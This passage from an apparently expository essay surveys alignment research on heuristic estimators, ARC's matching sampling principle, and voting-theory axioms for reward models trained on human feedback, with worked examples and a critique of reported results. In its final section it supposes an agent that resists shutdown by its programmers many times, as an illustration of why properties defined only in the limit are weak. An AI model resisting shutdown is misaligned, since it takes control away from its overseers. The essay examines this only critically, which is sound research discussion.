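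The basic principle is to presume two quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are fair coin flips, and a circuit outputs 1 if two conditions hold: *x* and *y* are both heads, and *x* and *z* are both heads. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so the first estimate is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Then someone points out that both conditions depend on *x*. The output is 1 only if all three coins land heads, so the estimate should rise to 1/8. The open problem is to find an estimator that accepts good arguments like this one but not spurious ones.

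Christiano and colleagues proposed a set of coherence conditions that any adequate estimator should meet. Later work concentrated on linearity, which requires the estimate for a sum to equal the sum of the estimates, and respect for proofs, which requires the estimate to agree with whatever has been proved.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) considers a new desideratum, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates a quantity at 10 but predicts, from the same arguments, that this is 2 too low, its estimate should have been 12. The paper explores two strict versions, but it is hard to tell whether a given estimator satisfies them. It therefore considers a looser property, accuracy, which requires only that the errors average out to zero over a family of quantities. This allows large errors on individual quantities, but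 the paper still describes obstacles to building an accurate estimator for two sample problems.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later took up the goal of outperforming random sampling. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* gives the conjecture behind this goal, the "matching sampling principle", which holds that a method that analyses the structure of a problem can estimate whatever sampling can, at least as well. One attraction of the principle is that people can test it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) finds eliciting latent knowledge convincing as philosophy but reports trouble turning it into experiments on current models. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the matching sampling principle had produced many concrete technical problems, and that older overviews leave out much of what is now central.

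In one respect this goal is more ambitious than the old list. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the full account of ARC's result for untrained networks, conjectures that analysis can match *any* estimation procedure if the analysis can use the history of how training selected the network's weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

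By late 2026, the evidence still covered far fewer cases than the conjecture did. ARC reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on averages of random products, and has started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. Neither the methods nor the contest has produced the general estimator that the 2022 paper asked for.

People also disagree about whether any systematic search can find good explanations of trained networks. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a defender of the plan compares the search to ordinary training. Models do learn general regularities in training, though a sceptic might have doubted that it would ever compress "apples fall" and "pears fall" into one theory. The analogy gives some reason for hope, but it doesn't show that finding an explanation takes no more compute than training the model.

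### Annotators as voters

When developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses, they usually fit a reward model first. It gives each response a number, and they then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treat the annotators as voters and the responses as candidates, and ask whether the reward model satisfies two axioms from voting theory:

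- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority about every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, then it does.

The words "is able to produce" already weaken the second axiom. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which score each response by adding up its numerical features with fixed weights. No choice of weights can produce some rankings, so the axiom doesn't require those rankings.

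Standard training picks the weights that minimise a loss, which grows with the size of the reward's disagreement with annotators. Ge and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of losses including the usual one, linear rewards trained this way can violate both axioms. Their proof uses six responses, but four are enough.

Suppose each response has two features. Two annotators weight these by 1 and 3, and a third annotator weights them by −1 and 0. Each annotator compares every pair of responses, and standard training on their choices gives weights of about 0.34 and 0.19.

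| Response | Features | Score for the first two annotators | Score for the third | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All three annotators prefer D to C, but the trained reward ranks C above D. A linear reward could have ranked D above C, since the first two annotators' own weights do. The axiom therefore conflicts with the way people train the model, and isn't too strong for linear rewards here.

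Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain such failures with the idea of a budget. Where annotators disagree, a large difference in reward increases the loss whichever response it favours, so training keeps the weights small. Which small weights it selects then depends mostly on pairs that differ a lot, such as A and C. C and D are so alike that reversing them adds almost nothing to the loss. In this example the reversal would hardly matter in practice either, but the proof does not guarantee that reversals are always this slight.

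Ge and colleagues looked for a rule that satisfies both axioms. Training on the majority's choice in each pair satisfies majority consistency, but they prove that every linear rule that uses only those choices sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. Their solution fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward can place there without breaking a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. This satisfies both axioms as long as each annotator's ranking comes from some linear reward. Checking that assumption requires asking annotators for complete rankings.

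Enforcing unanimity can also make a rule lose another property. Another rule picks the linear ranking with the fewest disagreements with annotators. It satisfies separability, which roughly means that if two groups of voters each produce the same ranking, they still produce it when combined. But it can violate unanimous preferences, and when Ge and colleagues added a requirement to respect them, the rule lost separability.

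### More flexible rewards and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree *d*, they construct *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses on which standard training violates both axioms. That is 4 responses for a linear reward, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They also prove that unanimity can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, given a suitable limit on the size of the weights.

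These theorems show that each model fails on some set of responses, but not how often this happens with real datasets. With completely unrestricted rewards, the usual training method respects unanimity on the responses in its training data. But a reward model also has to score new responses, so it can't just store a separate number for each training response.

Hollender and Kraiczy then keep the linear reward and change the data. If the compared responses differ equally often in every direction, and by the same amount, standard training respects unanimity under some further assumptions, but majority consistency can still fail. They suggest developers might get closer to this ideal case by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

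They also give a reason to care about unanimity, even though a large crowd of annotators will rarely agree unanimously about anything. The voters in their model can be principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people. One response can easily be worse than another on each of three principles, and it would be odd to reward the worse response more highly.

### Measuring the shortfall

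Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, calculate how far a linear reward must depart from linearity to satisfy the axioms. They give each response its own correction, called slack, which can be positive or negative. They look for the weights and corrections that satisfy the axioms with the least total absolute slack. A response counts as ranked above another only if it scores higher by at least a chosen margin.

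If three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings. A positive weight ranks them *c*, *b*, *a* and a negative weight ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*. If the annotators want *b*, *c*, *a*, no weight works, because putting *b* above *c* requires a negative weight and putting *c* above *a* requires a positive one.

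Nasipuri and colleagues fix this with a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for *b*. The rewards become 0 for *a*, 2.001 for *b* and 2 for *c*, which gives the right order with a margin of 0.001. These values are only an illustration, and the minimum slack is much smaller. With a weight of 0.0005, the linear rewards are 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. Adding a slack of 0.0015 to *b* raises its reward to 0.002, so the rewards for *b*, *c* and *a* are exactly 0.001 apart.

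The least slack is therefore 1.5 times the margin, as long as the limit on the weights allows it. Halving the margin halves the slack without making the annotators' ranking any more linear. With a weight of zero, the ranking depends entirely on the corrections, which need a slack of 2 margins (one up for *b*, one down for *a*). The linear part therefore reduces the slack by only a quarter in this example. The total slack is hard to interpret without knowing the margin and how much slack the corrections would need alone.

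Slack also differs from the number of broken preferences, so a weight that needs less slack can break more of them. In another of their examples, four responses have the feature values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a single annotator ranks them, from best to worst, as −1, −2, 60, −3. The least slack needed is about 3.03, with a negative weight that would reverse four of the six pairs without the slack. A positive weight needs more slack, about 4.95, but would reverse only two.

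Nobody can calculate a correction for a response that doesn't exist yet, so developers would deploy only the weights. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each pair that the weights fail to rank correctly by the required margin, and accept more slack in return.

They tested the method on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in total, and described each statement with 768 features.

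| Share of preferences reversed | Standard training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The violation rate was 16.12 percentage points lower than under standard training, a relative reduction of about 92%. Nasipuri and colleagues report this as a 16.12% reduction.

These figures count violations among the statements used to fit the weights. Nasipuri and colleagues describe no test on new statements, although reward models are meant to score new responses. With 768 weights, a method that aims directly at these preferences has a lot of freedom to fit them. The new method's advantage shrank with fewer features. With 150, it reversed 23.48% of all preferences, compared with 25.71% for standard training. In five of eight runs with fewer features, standard training reversed fewer of the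 *unanimous* preferences than the new method did. Nasipuri and colleagues also stopped standard training after at most 100 rounds of optimisation and limited its weights to the same range, which may explain part of the large gap at 768.

### What each weakening costs

No test can show that a system lacks a property defined only in the limit, because such a property allows any finite number of early failures. That may be tolerable for a reasoner whose mistakes cost a few cents each. It would be a poor way to weaken the shutdown list, because an agent that resisted its programmers a million times and never again would satisfy "does not resist shutdown" in the limit.

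Requiring a new method to do at least as well as a rival, such as sampling, gives people something to test today, but the new method may inherit the rival's weaknesses. A sample of a million runs will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion catastrophe and estimate its probability as zero. About one such sample in a thousand will include a single case and give an estimate of one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. A program that always answers "zero" has an average squared error a thousand times lower than sampling does, though it is useless as a warning. That program therefore trivially meets the "at least as good as sampling" requirement for rare events, unless the measure of error penalises calling a rare event impossible.

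Restricting the conditions under which a property must hold keeps it at full strength there, but someone then has to maintain those conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy's guarantee depends on who selects the comparisons and how. A company that keeps adding whatever comparisons its users make may lose the guarantee without noticing.

Counting violations requires no such conditions, and it shows how large the shortfall is on the data at hand. But the combined percentage counts reversing a unanimous preference about a dangerous answer the same as reversing a three-to-two vote about wording. Nasipuri and colleagues do rank the two axioms in one situation, when majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, so they discard some majority preferences but never a unanimous one. Developers could apply the same priority to the weights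 they deploy, by requiring every unanimous preference to hold wherever some linear reward allows it and counting only the violated majority preferences. The headline percentage would probably be higher, but at least one voter would agree with the resulting ranking in each remaining violation.
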